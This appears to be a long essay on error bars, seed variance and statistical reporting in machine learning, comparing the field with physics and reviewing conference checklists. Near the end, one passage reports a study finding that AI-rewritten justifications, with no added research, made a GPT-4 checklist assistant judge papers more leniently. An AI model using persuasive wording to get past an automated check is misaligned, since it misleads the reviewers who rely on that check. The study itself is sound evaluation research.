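*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. All seven had the same network design and the same budget for random hyperparameter searches, and were tested on four collections of images. With a large enough budget, nearly all the variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. Lucic and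 colleagues concluded that reported improvements could come from more computing and tuning instead of better algorithms.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two recent designs that had beaten it in published results. They tuned all three equally, using an automatic tuner that tried thousands of settings, and the LSTM beat both newer designs. The table shows the perplexity of networks of similar size on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

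| Design | Published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (designed by an automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Seed variance can't explain the reversal. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds and found that perplexity varied by about 0.4. Rounding differences on the graphics processor produced almost as much variation with the seed fixed. Melis and colleagues judged a gap of 1.0 to be statistically reliable, and the LSTM's final perplexity was 1.4 lower than one competing model's and 3.9 lower than the other's. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the original researchers had tuned the newer network more thoroughly than the LSTM.

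### Separating the sources of variation

By 2021, researchers had shown that seeds, tuning and the choice of data could all change a result, but most had studied one or two at a time. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied each separately on five tasks: classifying small images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule.

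| Source of variation | How the team varied it | Size of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training and test examples | 200 random samples from the same data | Largest |
| Initial weights | 200 seeds | Generally less than half the variance from the choice of examples |
| Order of the training examples | 200 seeds | Similar to the initial weights |
| Hyperparameter search | 20 independent searches for each of three search methods | On average, similar to the initial weights |

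The effects interact, so the total variance is not the sum of their separate variances. The choice of examples matters so much mainly because test sets are finite. For an accuracy p on n test examples, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). This gives 2.8 percentage points for the sentence-implication task, which had 277 test examples and an accuracy of about 66%, and 0.3 points for the small images, which had 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of 91%. The measured variation closely matched these predictions.

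Researchers usually average several seeds on one fixed data split, which leaves out the largest source of variation, the choice of split. All the runs use the same split and the same hyperparameter search, so their errors are correlated. The variance of their average follows the same formula as for Dietterich's overlapping splits. If the correlation is one half, averaging 100 runs is only about as precise as averaging two independent ones.

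Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 runs with different initial weights was only about as precise as averaging two independent repetitions of the whole process, even on the task where it worked best. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was equivalent to between two and 100 repetitions, depending on the task. The added variation makes the average more precise because it stops all the runs from sharing the same chance error. With this method, 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the team repeated the hyperparameter search each time.

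The team compared this noise with the improvements in published records on its benchmarks. The average improvement was about two standard deviations of a single result. The difference between two single results has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, so a typical record beat its predecessor by about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Many of the gains were probably real, but one run of each method was not enough to show this.

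### Counting wins

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend asking how often one method beats another. A researcher trains methods A and B in pairs, giving both the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds. This cancels much of the luck that they share. The researcher then calculates

> P(A > B) = pairs in which A scores higher / total pairs

and finds a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping the pairs. The bottom of the interval must be above 50%, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The top must be above 75%, because otherwise the advantage is too small to matter. The 75% is a convention that the team chose because it separated noise from typical published improvements on all five tasks. For two methods with equal, bell-shaped spreads, it corresponds to a gain of about one standard deviation.

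The recommended number of pairs is 29. In an invented example, A wins 22 of them (76%), with an interval of roughly 59% to 90%, so it passes both conditions. If A had won only 17 (59%), the interval would have included 50% and the comparison would have been inconclusive.

The team simulated the main ways of deciding between two methods:

| Decision rule | Equal methods declared different | Meaningful gains missed |
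|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average 50 runs and require a gain of typical published size | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Count wins across 50 pairs | About 5% | About 30% |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula intended to limit missed gains to 5%. The simulation used 50 pairs and the less compute-intensive procedure, with a single hyperparameter search, and it missed 30% of gains, which suggests that the 5% limit is optimistic. The test is still much better than the alternatives, but it applies only when researchers can retrain both methods.

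### Intervals from a handful of runs

In some fields, even 29 runs take too much computing time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. The paper studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that requires less computation, with 26 games and only two or three hours of play per game for each algorithm. Most papers using that benchmark had used three or five runs.

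The team trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game. It then drew small sets of runs at random to see what other researchers might have reported. The usual summary was the median score across the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. These medians varied so much from one set to another that DER may be a better algorithm than OTR, even though OTR's published score was higher. A dependable median required 50 to 100 runs.

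The median was also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor. Another algorithm, CURL, appeared to beat DER because CURL's reported result was its maximum score instead of its score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

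"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. An ordinary average gives too much weight to exceptional games. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on one game, which would add about 0.9 to an average over 55 games. The median ignores too much, because it would not change if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games.

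To get a confidence interval, a researcher with three runs per game draws three at random from each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. The researcher does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the calculation combines many games, the interval is useful even when each game has few runs.

Resampling worked well with ten runs per game, but with three it produced intervals that were too narrow. Three runs rarely include the extreme scores, and resampling can only reuse scores that were observed. For an ordinary average, the standard deviation of the resampled results is typically √(2/3) of what it should be, or 18% too small. An interval labelled 95% would then cover the true value about 89% of the time.

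Agarwal and colleagues also checked claims on other benchmarks. On a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several new algorithms had only a 50% to 70% chance of outscoring the older one on a randomly chosen game.

Researchers have since adopted the method, though not always with more runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports intervals from 50,000 resamplings of 56 Atari tasks with three seeds each. These intervals are better than a score alone, but Agarwal's results suggest they are somewhat too narrow.

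### When the seed decides the result

Seed variance matters most when the claimed gain is small compared with the spread between runs. Henderson and colleagues needed only five seeds to show that DDPG beat TRPO on HalfCheetah, because DDPG's average reward was 5,037 and TRPO's was 1,255. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TRPO's 95% interval was only 2,854 to 3,076, and their power analysis indicated that TRPO needed no more runs. But TRPO beat DDPG on Hopper, so a paper that tested only one of the robots could have reached a statistically sound but misleading conclusion about which algorithm was better.

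Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable, but the result may not be representative of other seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on robot-simulation software, five training runs with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. Someone who reran only the published seed would confirm the published number but would not see this variation.

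In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) followed up the finding that the choice of examples matters most by training and testing methods on many random splits of the same data. The data included images of tissue samples and text used to fine-tune language models, that is, to train already trained models further on a narrower task. With 20 splits, the noise from the finite test set fell as much as if that set had been up to about 11 times larger. An older approximation implied a limit of about five times. This gain excludes the differences between trained copies, which the team measured separately.

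Large language models are much harder to study in this way because retraining them is expensive. Two of Bouthillier's five tasks used BERT, an early language model, but every run started from the same pretrained copy. The seeds changed only the fine-tuning, including the initial weights of a small final layer. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledged that BERT's original training also involved chance and said they lacked the time and resources to repeat it.

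The same limit applies to anyone who fine-tunes a single released model with several seeds, for example to test whether a training method makes models more honest. The spread between the runs shows how reliably the method works on that model, but not how it would work if the model had been pretrained with a different seed.

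## Why the two fields reward different habits

Retraining a large model is expensive, which is an obvious reason for a missing error bar. It can't be the only reason, because researchers also published single scores for small programs, such as the language taggers that Reimers and Gurevych later reran dozens of times. Other possible causes are what each field tries to show, how easily rivals can check it, who suffers from a mistake, how quickly papers appear and who pays for the work. The evidence for these causes consists of a few counts, some history based on interviews and archives, and a good deal of argument.

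### Measuring a quantity or winning a comparison

A physicist can do little with a measured value without a stated error. CDF's mass for the W boson was 76.5 MeV above the Standard Model prediction, which is a serious problem for the theory if the error is 9 MeV but not if it is 90 MeV. A small error is also an achievement, and the muon collaboration put its error, 127 ppb, in the title of its paper.

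A machine learning paper usually claims that a new method is better than an old one, and a higher score seems to be enough to support the claim. An error bar can't make a losing method the winner, and it may show that the winning method's lead is too small to count, so researchers have little to gain from reporting one.

A record score also became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning venues, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024). The paper traces the history of AI research through interviews, archives and publication counts. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how efficiently a method learned, but tables of final scores largely replaced these plots. The evidence for this account is historical, and the publication counts track which techniques researchers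 used, so they don't show why reviewers accepted papers.

Publishing only the methods that beat the old one inflates results even if every researcher is honest. Suppose that many groups each invent a method exactly as good as the old one and compare a single run of each. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, about half the groups will win by chance, by an average of 1.1 points, and only those groups will have a result to publish. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

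Physicists can publish unsuccessful searches. The sociologist Knorr Cetina observed large CERN experiments and reports in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* that when a search found nothing, the physicists calculated which masses they had ruled out and published that limit. She thought limits were perhaps the most frequent output of such experiments.

However, studying nature does not by itself produce these habits. Knorr Cetina compared the physicists with molecular biologists, who were not as preoccupied with errors and limits. She described the biologists' approach as variation and "selection by success", which also fits how many machine learning researchers develop models. She suspected that most sciences were closer to biology in this respect, which would make physics unusual.

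Psychologists also study nature, and they routinely report statistical tests. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, draws on hundreds of papers to compare errors in psychology and machine learning. Psychologists needed statistically significant results to publish, so they had an incentive to try different analyses until one worked. Many published findings then failed when others repeated the experiments. Machine learning researchers have a similar incentive to search for a record score. The comparison does not measure how often either happens, but it suggests that requiring a statistic does little good if researchers are rewarded for only one outcome.

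### Whether rivals can check

Nobody outside the muon collaboration can easily repeat its measurement, because the storage ring is a unique instrument. Readers have to rely largely on the collaboration's own account of its errors. Machine learning researchers can often download a rival's code and run it, which may make published error estimates seem less necessary.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. In an earlier study they cite, independent researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared both, but only 5 of 15 that shared data alone. These samples are small, and the 95% intervals for the two reproduction rates (49% to 97% and 15% to 58%) overlap.

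Comparing single scores was already a well-established habit in machine learning in 2014, when rivals could not have rerun most papers' experiments from shared code and data. This timing does not fit the idea that open code replaced error bars.

Researchers who can check a result may still have little reason to publish what they find. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a new training algorithm that appeared to beat a standard one because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who found the mistake reported it only on Twitter, saying the field would not value a paper about it. In another case, a published critique had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that part of their evidence is anecdotal.

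Some machine learning claims are also hard to refute with new data. Hullman and colleagues note that benchmark creators rarely describe the source of their examples precisely enough for anyone to draw another sample. A benchmark score then describes only how one model did on one set of questions, so results on new questions cannot contradict it. Recht and his colleagues did rebuild the ImageNet test set, but it was a large project and had its own systematic error.

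Some cosmic microwave background researchers also told Oser that openness was their reason for not blinding. This suggests that open data can weaken the demand for blinding. Openness doesn't explain missing error bars, because cosmologists routinely publish those.

### Who pays for a mistake

Physicists in a large collaboration have strong reasons to avoid embarrassing errors. Knorr-Cetina writes in *How Superorganisms Change* that an experiment can last up to twenty years, the better part of a working life. Its members speak for the group rather than themselves, and they depend on their colleagues' trust from one experiment to the next. They make the most important choices at the start, when they settle on partners and equipment. Other physicists then have to take the result seriously whether it is positive or negative. A member therefore gains less from a striking number than a lone author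 would, while a mistake can damage everyone's reputation.

Machine learning projects are smaller and shorter. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accepted papers about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks, had a median of five authors. In its survey of authors, the median project took 123 days. The penalty for a mistake may also be small. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no procedure for attaching a correction.

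The evidence is observational for physics and mostly anecdotal for machine learning, and historical cases limit how much it can explain. Millikan published an uncertainty with his value for the electron's charge in 1913, long before physicists formed large collaborations. Dunnington hid his answer from himself with the help of one machinist. A large team doesn't guarantee good habits either, since the CERN group that reported the split A2 meson deceived itself, and DeepSeek-AI published its comparison table without uncertainties. But once physicists believe in blinding, a collaboration can help enforce it. In BaBar's internal review, colleagues could withhold permission to uncover a result.

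### Speed and volume

The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014, when one of them did not meet, and 12,026 in 2024. NeurIPS, the largest, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. At three reviews each, those submissions would require more than 81,000 reviews within several weeks. A reviewer can see in seconds whether a paper's method has the highest score in the table, but judging an error analysis takes much longer.

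Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list rapid growth and a shortage of reviewers among the possible causes of weak papers, but call the causes uncertain. They also note that in 1976, when the field was tiny by today's standards, Drew McDermott accused AI researchers of abandoning self-discipline. Recent growth therefore didn't create careless habits, though it may help preserve them.

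Standards can rise as a field publishes more papers. The share of papers with open code rose from 13% to 69% while the number of papers grew tenfold. In physics, a large volume of results led to a stricter standard, the five-sigma rule.

The pace of each project may matter more than the number of papers. Knorr Cetina followed two CERN experiments that the laboratory approved in 1978 and dismantled in 1991. After an upgrade, they collected data in only four periods of about four months between 1987 and 1990. The physicists spent more time designing, building and understanding their equipment than on anything to do with data. They had years to study possible errors, and they needed them, because in one search they expected about 40 top quarks among six million candidate events. A machine learning researcher with a four-month project and a rival working on the same benchmark has much less time.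 The account of the physicists' work comes from observation, but the effect of pace on error bars is an inference.

### The price of repeated runs

Repeating a training run can take most of a project's time. Suppose one run takes three days on four graphics processors (GPUs), the median number in the accepted papers that Hao and colleagues studied. Detecting a gain equal to the standard deviation across seeds takes about 16 runs of each of the two methods. With only those four GPUs, the 32 runs would take 96 days of a 123-day project.

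Training a large language model many times is prohibitively expensive. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate of $1 million to $2 million for training the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Thirty-two runs would cost $32 million to $64 million.

But physicists can't afford to repeat their experiments either. Nobody builds a second muon ring to find the standard error of the first. They estimate the statistical error from the data of one experiment, and machine learning researchers can do the same for some of their errors:

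| Source of uncertainty | What the researcher needs | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Finite test set | The score and the number of independent questions | None |
| Difference between two finished models on one test | Each model's right and wrong answers | None |
| Random choice of words in a model's answers | Several attempts at the test | None |
| Seed variance in fine-tuning | Several short training runs | Some |
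| Seed variance in pretraining | Several complete training runs | A great deal |

The expense of training is a good reason to leave out the last row and sometimes the fourth, but not the first two, which take a few lines of code. DeepSeek-AI, for example, had already made 904 attempts at the tasks in one benchmark and could have calculated an error from them. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers may cut corners because measuring variance in large models is expensive, but that explanation is plausible only for the costly rows.

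Most of the papers Hao and colleagues examined did not involve training a foundation model from scratch. About 13% concentrated on pretraining, while 49% concentrated on inference, or running a finished model. Many projects were also modest, with a median of four GPUs, although a few enormous ones raised the average to 46. The GPU figures are incomplete because fewer than 17% of papers stated how many they used.

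The same study gives only weak support to the idea that more computing power helps papers get accepted. Its introduction links greater access to GPUs with higher acceptance rates. The study directly compares accepted and rejected papers at only one conference, ICLR, which makes its rejected papers public. Rejected papers there used less computing on average, but the distributions for the two groups were very similar. Papers that used more GPUs had slightly more citations, and the link was stronger for total processing speed. Well-funded institutions may also have better-known researchers, so this does not show that the computing led to the extra citations.

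Hao and colleagues did not record error bars, so they cannot show whether researchers gave up repeated runs to train larger models. Their survey does suggest that researchers run experiments they don't report. For 140 papers, they could compare the published number of GPUs with the first author's survey answer. The survey answer was higher for 65 of them, and respondents' comments suggest that some of the difference came from experiments left out of the paper.

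### The influence of companies

Companies now pay for much of the research in machine learning. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest approach because it guaranteed some improvement in benchmark scores. A company that sells a model also has a commercial interest in a simple claim that its model ranks first.

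Companies did not create the demand for a single number. Before DARPA introduced its contests in the 1980s, its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded. They relied partly on a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness", according to a history that Koch and Peterson quote. A contest score was easier to interpret and harder to fake. Universities also still produce most foundation-model papers. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry.

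Companies have a clearer effect on outside checking. Koch and Peterson write that OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models after GPT-3 in 2020, and that prestigious company laboratories only occasionally submit their reports for peer review. When a company withholds these details and skips peer review, outsiders can't retrain the model or insist on error bars. Such a model is as hard to check as a unique detector, which would be a reason to publish more about its errors.

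In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose keeping contests but tightening their rules. They argue that ordinary benchmarks don't suit models that accept almost any input and can produce almost any output. An independent organiser can stop developers from choosing a favourable test. But a contest still rewards first place, so its organisers would have to calculate error bars themselves or require contestants to report them.

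### Subfields that do report the spread

In the cases examined here, error bars are not most common where experiments take the least compute, which suggests that compute is not the main obstacle. Language taggers took little enough compute to retrain 86 times, yet their inventors based their claims on single published scores. Reinforcement learning on Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, yet researchers in that field have adopted confidence intervals, though they often calculate them from only three seeds. TabArena, which tests models on spreadsheet-like data, also reports standard deviations.

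Reinforcement learning researchers may have changed how they report error because noise like that in Henderson's ten runs was hard to ignore. On ImageNet, AlexNet's lead was too large for an error bar to matter. Particle physicists likewise adopted the five-sigma rule after drawing so many histograms that some were bound to show false particles. This explanation fits the examples better than cost does, but the examples weren't chosen to be representative.

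Error bars and blind analysis need separate explanations, because some physicists calculate errors without blinding their analyses. BaBar's physicists usually did not blind their exploratory searches, but they still had to calculate whether a peak could be due to chance. Physicists can calculate a statistical error from the data alone, but to blind an analysis they have to know in advance what to hide.

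Some of the difference may be an accident of history. *Epistemic Cultures* (Knorr Cetina, 1999) attributes the habits of scientific fields to "affinity, necessity, and historical coincidence". DARPA's contests would have ranked the teams just as well with an error bar beside each score. If the organisers had printed error bars in the 1980s, later researchers might have copied them along with the leaderboard.

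## Conference checklists since 2019 and what they changed

Since 2019, NeurIPS has required authors to fill in a checklist that includes a question about error bars, and other conferences have introduced similar lists. In at least one subfield, most papers now report the spread of their results. It is much less clear whether checklists caused this, and some researchers think they are the wrong way to improve error reporting.

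### From "alchemy" to a checklist

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. In a speech he also wrote with Recht, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists advanced metallurgy and glass-making while believing false theories, and he feared that his colleagues were also relying on methods that worked for reasons nobody understood. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, objected that engineers have often built useful things before anyone could explain them.

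The speech was mainly a plea for understanding, but other critics dealt more directly with how researchers reported results. In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers credited new designs with gains that came from better tuning. Henderson's team had recently shown that two sets of runs of the same algorithm could look like results from two different algorithms.

Joelle Pineau, a member of that team, helped turn such complaints into a checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how NeurIPS tried it on the final versions of its 2018 papers and made it compulsory for 2019 submissions. For each item, authors chose "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment. Two of the items were clearly defined error bars and an average reported with a measure of variation.

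For 87% of submissions, authors said on the checklist that they had clearly defined the statistics they used, but for 36%, they said that error bars did not apply to their results. Papers without experiments can't account for all of that 36%, because authors said they had described how they ran their experiments in 89% of submissions. Both answers must therefore have been given for at least 25% of submissions (36 + 89 − 100).

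Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Submissions that answered "yes" to many items had higher acceptance rates, but Pineau and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as the paper's topic. They found no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

NeurIPS also began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers that presented new algorithms. The share of final papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. ICML, which only encouraged authors to share code, reached 67% that year.

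### How the error-bar question grew

In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a broader checklist that also covered ethics and the effects of research on society. Its question about error bars has since become longer:

| Year | What NeurIPS asked for |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Clearly defined error bars, and an average with a measure of variation |
| 2021 | Error bars, for example across random seeds |
| 2023 | Error bars or other information about statistical significance |
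| 2024 | Error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about significance, with detailed guidance |

Under the 2024 guidance, authors should state what varied between runs, how they calculated the error bars, what they assumed, and whether each bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. The paper *probly* shows the same advice about sigmas and confidence levels still in use in 2026.

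The guidance also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. If a model gives a harmful answer to one of 100 questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a two-sigma bar runs from −1% to 3%. The formula is also unreliable for such rare events.

All this advice concerns statistical error. An author could follow every instruction without reporting how much the score would change with different prompts or a different scoring program, which physicists would report separately as systematic error.

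Authors can also answer "no" if they give a reason. One acceptable reason given in the instructions is that error bars would have taken too much computing. This justifies not measuring variation between training runs, but not leaving out the error from a finite test set. The checklist is therefore much weaker than the internal review at BaBar, where colleagues could refuse permission to uncover a result.

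### Counting papers that report uncertainty

The most careful early count is *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018). The three researchers started with 679 abstracts from NIPS 2017, the year of Rahimi's speech, and kept papers that proposed a new method for learning from labelled examples in tables of data. Two of them read each paper, and the third read it too if the first two disagreed.

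Of the 121 papers in the final count, 39 (32%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 41%) gave confidence intervals for their results. None of the 39 explained the calculation or cited a source for the method. Only four papers formally tested whether the new method was better than another.

It is hard to tell whether this was a decline. Demšar examined ICML papers from 1999 to 2003 and found confidence intervals or similar figures in 19% to 48% of them, depending on the year. He found formal comparisons in up to 53%, far above the 3% at NIPS. Király and colleagues suggest that practice probably got worse, but note that Demšar also counted some much simpler comparisons. Only 4% to 16% of the papers he examined used t tests.

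Bajgar and colleagues used a quicker method, a text search, for ICLR 2017. Of the 194 papers, 11 contained "confidence interval" and 11 others contained at least one of nine terms such as "t-test" or "p-value", together 11% of the total. The count could be too high, because a paper can mention a test without using it. It could also undercount error bars, because the search did not look for standard deviations or ± signs.

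A much larger count covers graph learning, in which models learn from networks such as molecules or links between web pages. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. A paper counted as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results included one. The share of papers meeting this threshold rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022 and has stayed there.

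| Papers | Method | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017, 121 papers on tabular data | People read each paper | Confidence intervals | 32% |
| The same papers | People read each paper | A formal test against another method | 3% |
| ICLR 2017, 194 papers | Text search | The phrase "confidence interval" | 6% |
| NeurIPS 2019, all submissions | Authors' own answers | Error bars "not applicable" | 36% |
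| Graph learning, 2017 | Language models read the tables | Standard deviations on over 30% of results | 36.4% |
| Graph learning, since 2022 | Language models read the tables | Standard deviations on over 30% of results | About 80% |

These figures don't form a single series. Excluding formal tests, the three shares for 2017 range from 6% to 36% because they cover different subfields and count different things. About 30 of the 74 points between the 6% at ICLR in 2017 and the 80% in graph learning in 2022 come from changing the subfield and the counting rule. The 2019 NeurIPS figure is based on authors' opinions and includes rejected papers.

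Only the graph learning count applies the same rule every year, so it is the best evidence of a real change. In a check on ten papers, 99% of the results extracted for the count were right, but the extraction missed more than a third of the results it should have found. This would distort the trend only if it missed results with standard deviations more often in some years than in others. A larger limitation is that the trend covers one subfield. Error reporting is still uncommon elsewhere. For example, another review examined 445 papers on language model benchmarks, and most did not report errors.

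### Did the checklists cause the change?

NeurIPS introduced its first checklist partway through the improvement in graph learning, so checklists could have contributed to it. But the share of papers with standard deviations did not rise further after NeurIPS expanded the checklist's wording in 2023 and 2024. The longer guidance may have led authors to explain their error bars better, which Ritzert did not measure.

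Coakley and colleagues tested whether checklists had an effect at the five conferences in their study of 56,800 papers. They tracked seven kinds of information that help others repeat an experiment: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), open code, open data, the division into training and test data, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. For each conference and each kind of information, they fitted one straight line to the yearly share of papers that included it before the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline, and another to the yearly share afterward. If the checklists had worked, the second line should usually have been steeper.

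Documentation improved faster after the checklists in only 15 of the 35 cases, when chance alone would give 17 or 18. The improvement had begun before the checklists, and Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that they accelerated it. They suggest that a broader movement towards open science may explain both the better documentation and the checklists.

Hardware was an exception, as the share of papers that described it rose faster at all five conferences after the checklists were introduced. At NeurIPS, the increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. If reporting of each of the seven kinds of information had an independent 50% chance of speeding up at each conference, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one kind would speed up at all five. But luck is a poor explanation for such a large jump at NeurIPS. Checklists may work best when they ask for facts that authors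 already know and can add in one sentence.

The test could also have missed a modest effect. It counts a tiny change in slope the same as a large one, and ICML's trend after its checklist is based on only two years of data. Reporting of some kinds of information had little room to improve, since 91% of papers already used open data by 2024. Authors also submit to several conferences, so habits they learned at NeurIPS could have raised the figures at other conferences before those had checklists. At NeurIPS, five of the seven trends became steeper, although chance would produce at least five about 23% of the time.

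The study is good evidence that checklists did not transform documentation in general. But error bars are not among the seven kinds of information, so the study can't show whether the question about them changed anything.

The study also estimates that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% between 2014 and 2024. Nobody repeated those experiments. The estimate multiplies the share of papers with open code and data by 86%, and the share with only open data by 33%. For 2024 this gives

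> 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% = 64%

The two success rates come from 22 earlier attempts to repeat a paper. The estimate therefore shows that sharing has increased, but not that the results have become more reliable.

### Checklists in language research

Conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, introduced their own checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) compared 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021 with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced, including summary statistics such as averages and error bars.

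This is some evidence that the checklist helped, but the comparison is biased towards showing an improvement. The earlier figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors' own answers, which can be too generous. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims to have provided code. Percentages from a sample of 50 papers also have a standard error of up to 7 points, so small increases could be due to chance.

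The wording of checklist items also affected the answers. At EMNLP, one of the four conferences, the share of authors who answered "yes" to the item on summary statistics differed by 27 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, after the organisers reworded it. In 2020 they asked how performance varied with the number of settings tried, and in 2021 they accepted any summary, such as an average or an error bar. Most other answers hardly changed across the four conferences, so Magnusson and colleagues concluded that reporting had stopped improving after an initial rise.

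Some authors probably did not take the checklist seriously. They answered "yes" to every item in 664 submissions (6% of the total), and these papers had lower acceptance rates than average. Reviewers were more positive about the checklist than those at NeurIPS. At the two conferences that surveyed them, 17% found it very useful and 60% somewhat useful.

### An AI assistant for the checklist

In 2024 NeurIPS tested whether a language model could check authors' checklist answers before they submitted their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 received each paper with its authors' answers to the 15 checklist questions and returned a score and suggestions for each question. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and only they saw the feedback.

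In a survey after the trial, more than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or checklist answers. But only 78 people responded, and volunteers may have been unusually keen. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. The trial had no control group, so it could not show that the assistant improved the papers.

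Goldberg and colleagues found a weakness in checklists when they tested an automated assistant for checking them. In 40 cases authors submitted a paper twice, and they tended to write much longer justifications the second time. The researchers then had an AI system rewrite some justifications, without adding any research, to see whether an author could fool the assistant. Its assessments became significantly more lenient. An author can therefore satisfy an automated check by explaining a missing error bar more persuasively instead of calculating it.

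### The July 2025 dispute

By July 2025 Recht, who had helped write the "alchemy" speech, was a prominent critic of the NeurIPS checklist. In a blog post, he dismissed its error-bar rules as "a weird obsession with statistics". The computer scientist Jessica Hullman quoted the phrase on another blog, in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, and asked what prompted it.

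In the discussion below her post, Hullman argued that the problem is overgeneralisation. A paper may show that a new method wins in a few situations, perhaps after favourable tuning, and then imply that it should replace everything before it. She agreed that significance tests were not the answer and that more statistics could make weak work look rigorous. But she objected to papers in which readers can't tell what an error bar represents, and she asked what else would bring claims into line with the evidence if critics reject better reporting of uncertainty.

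In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) proposed a single requirement, that authors share their code, data and models. He endorsed a commenter's view that machine learning papers have become advertisements for pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared software. Readers can try the code and decide whether to adopt it. He credited the field's progress to shared data, code that anyone can run and competitive testing. He thought classical statistics had given machine learning researchers bad advice and made them concentrate on the wrong type of error. NeurIPS asks for details about error bars but does not require code, which he blamed on companies' influence over the conferences.

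Recht has good evidence that systematic errors can matter more than statistical ones. In his team's ImageNet study, the drop in accuracy on new photographs was far larger than the confidence intervals. Graph learning is another example. Most papers there now report standard deviations, but these do not correct a comparison with a badly tuned competitor. Ritzert found that 67% of the papers analysed gave at least one existing method a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it.

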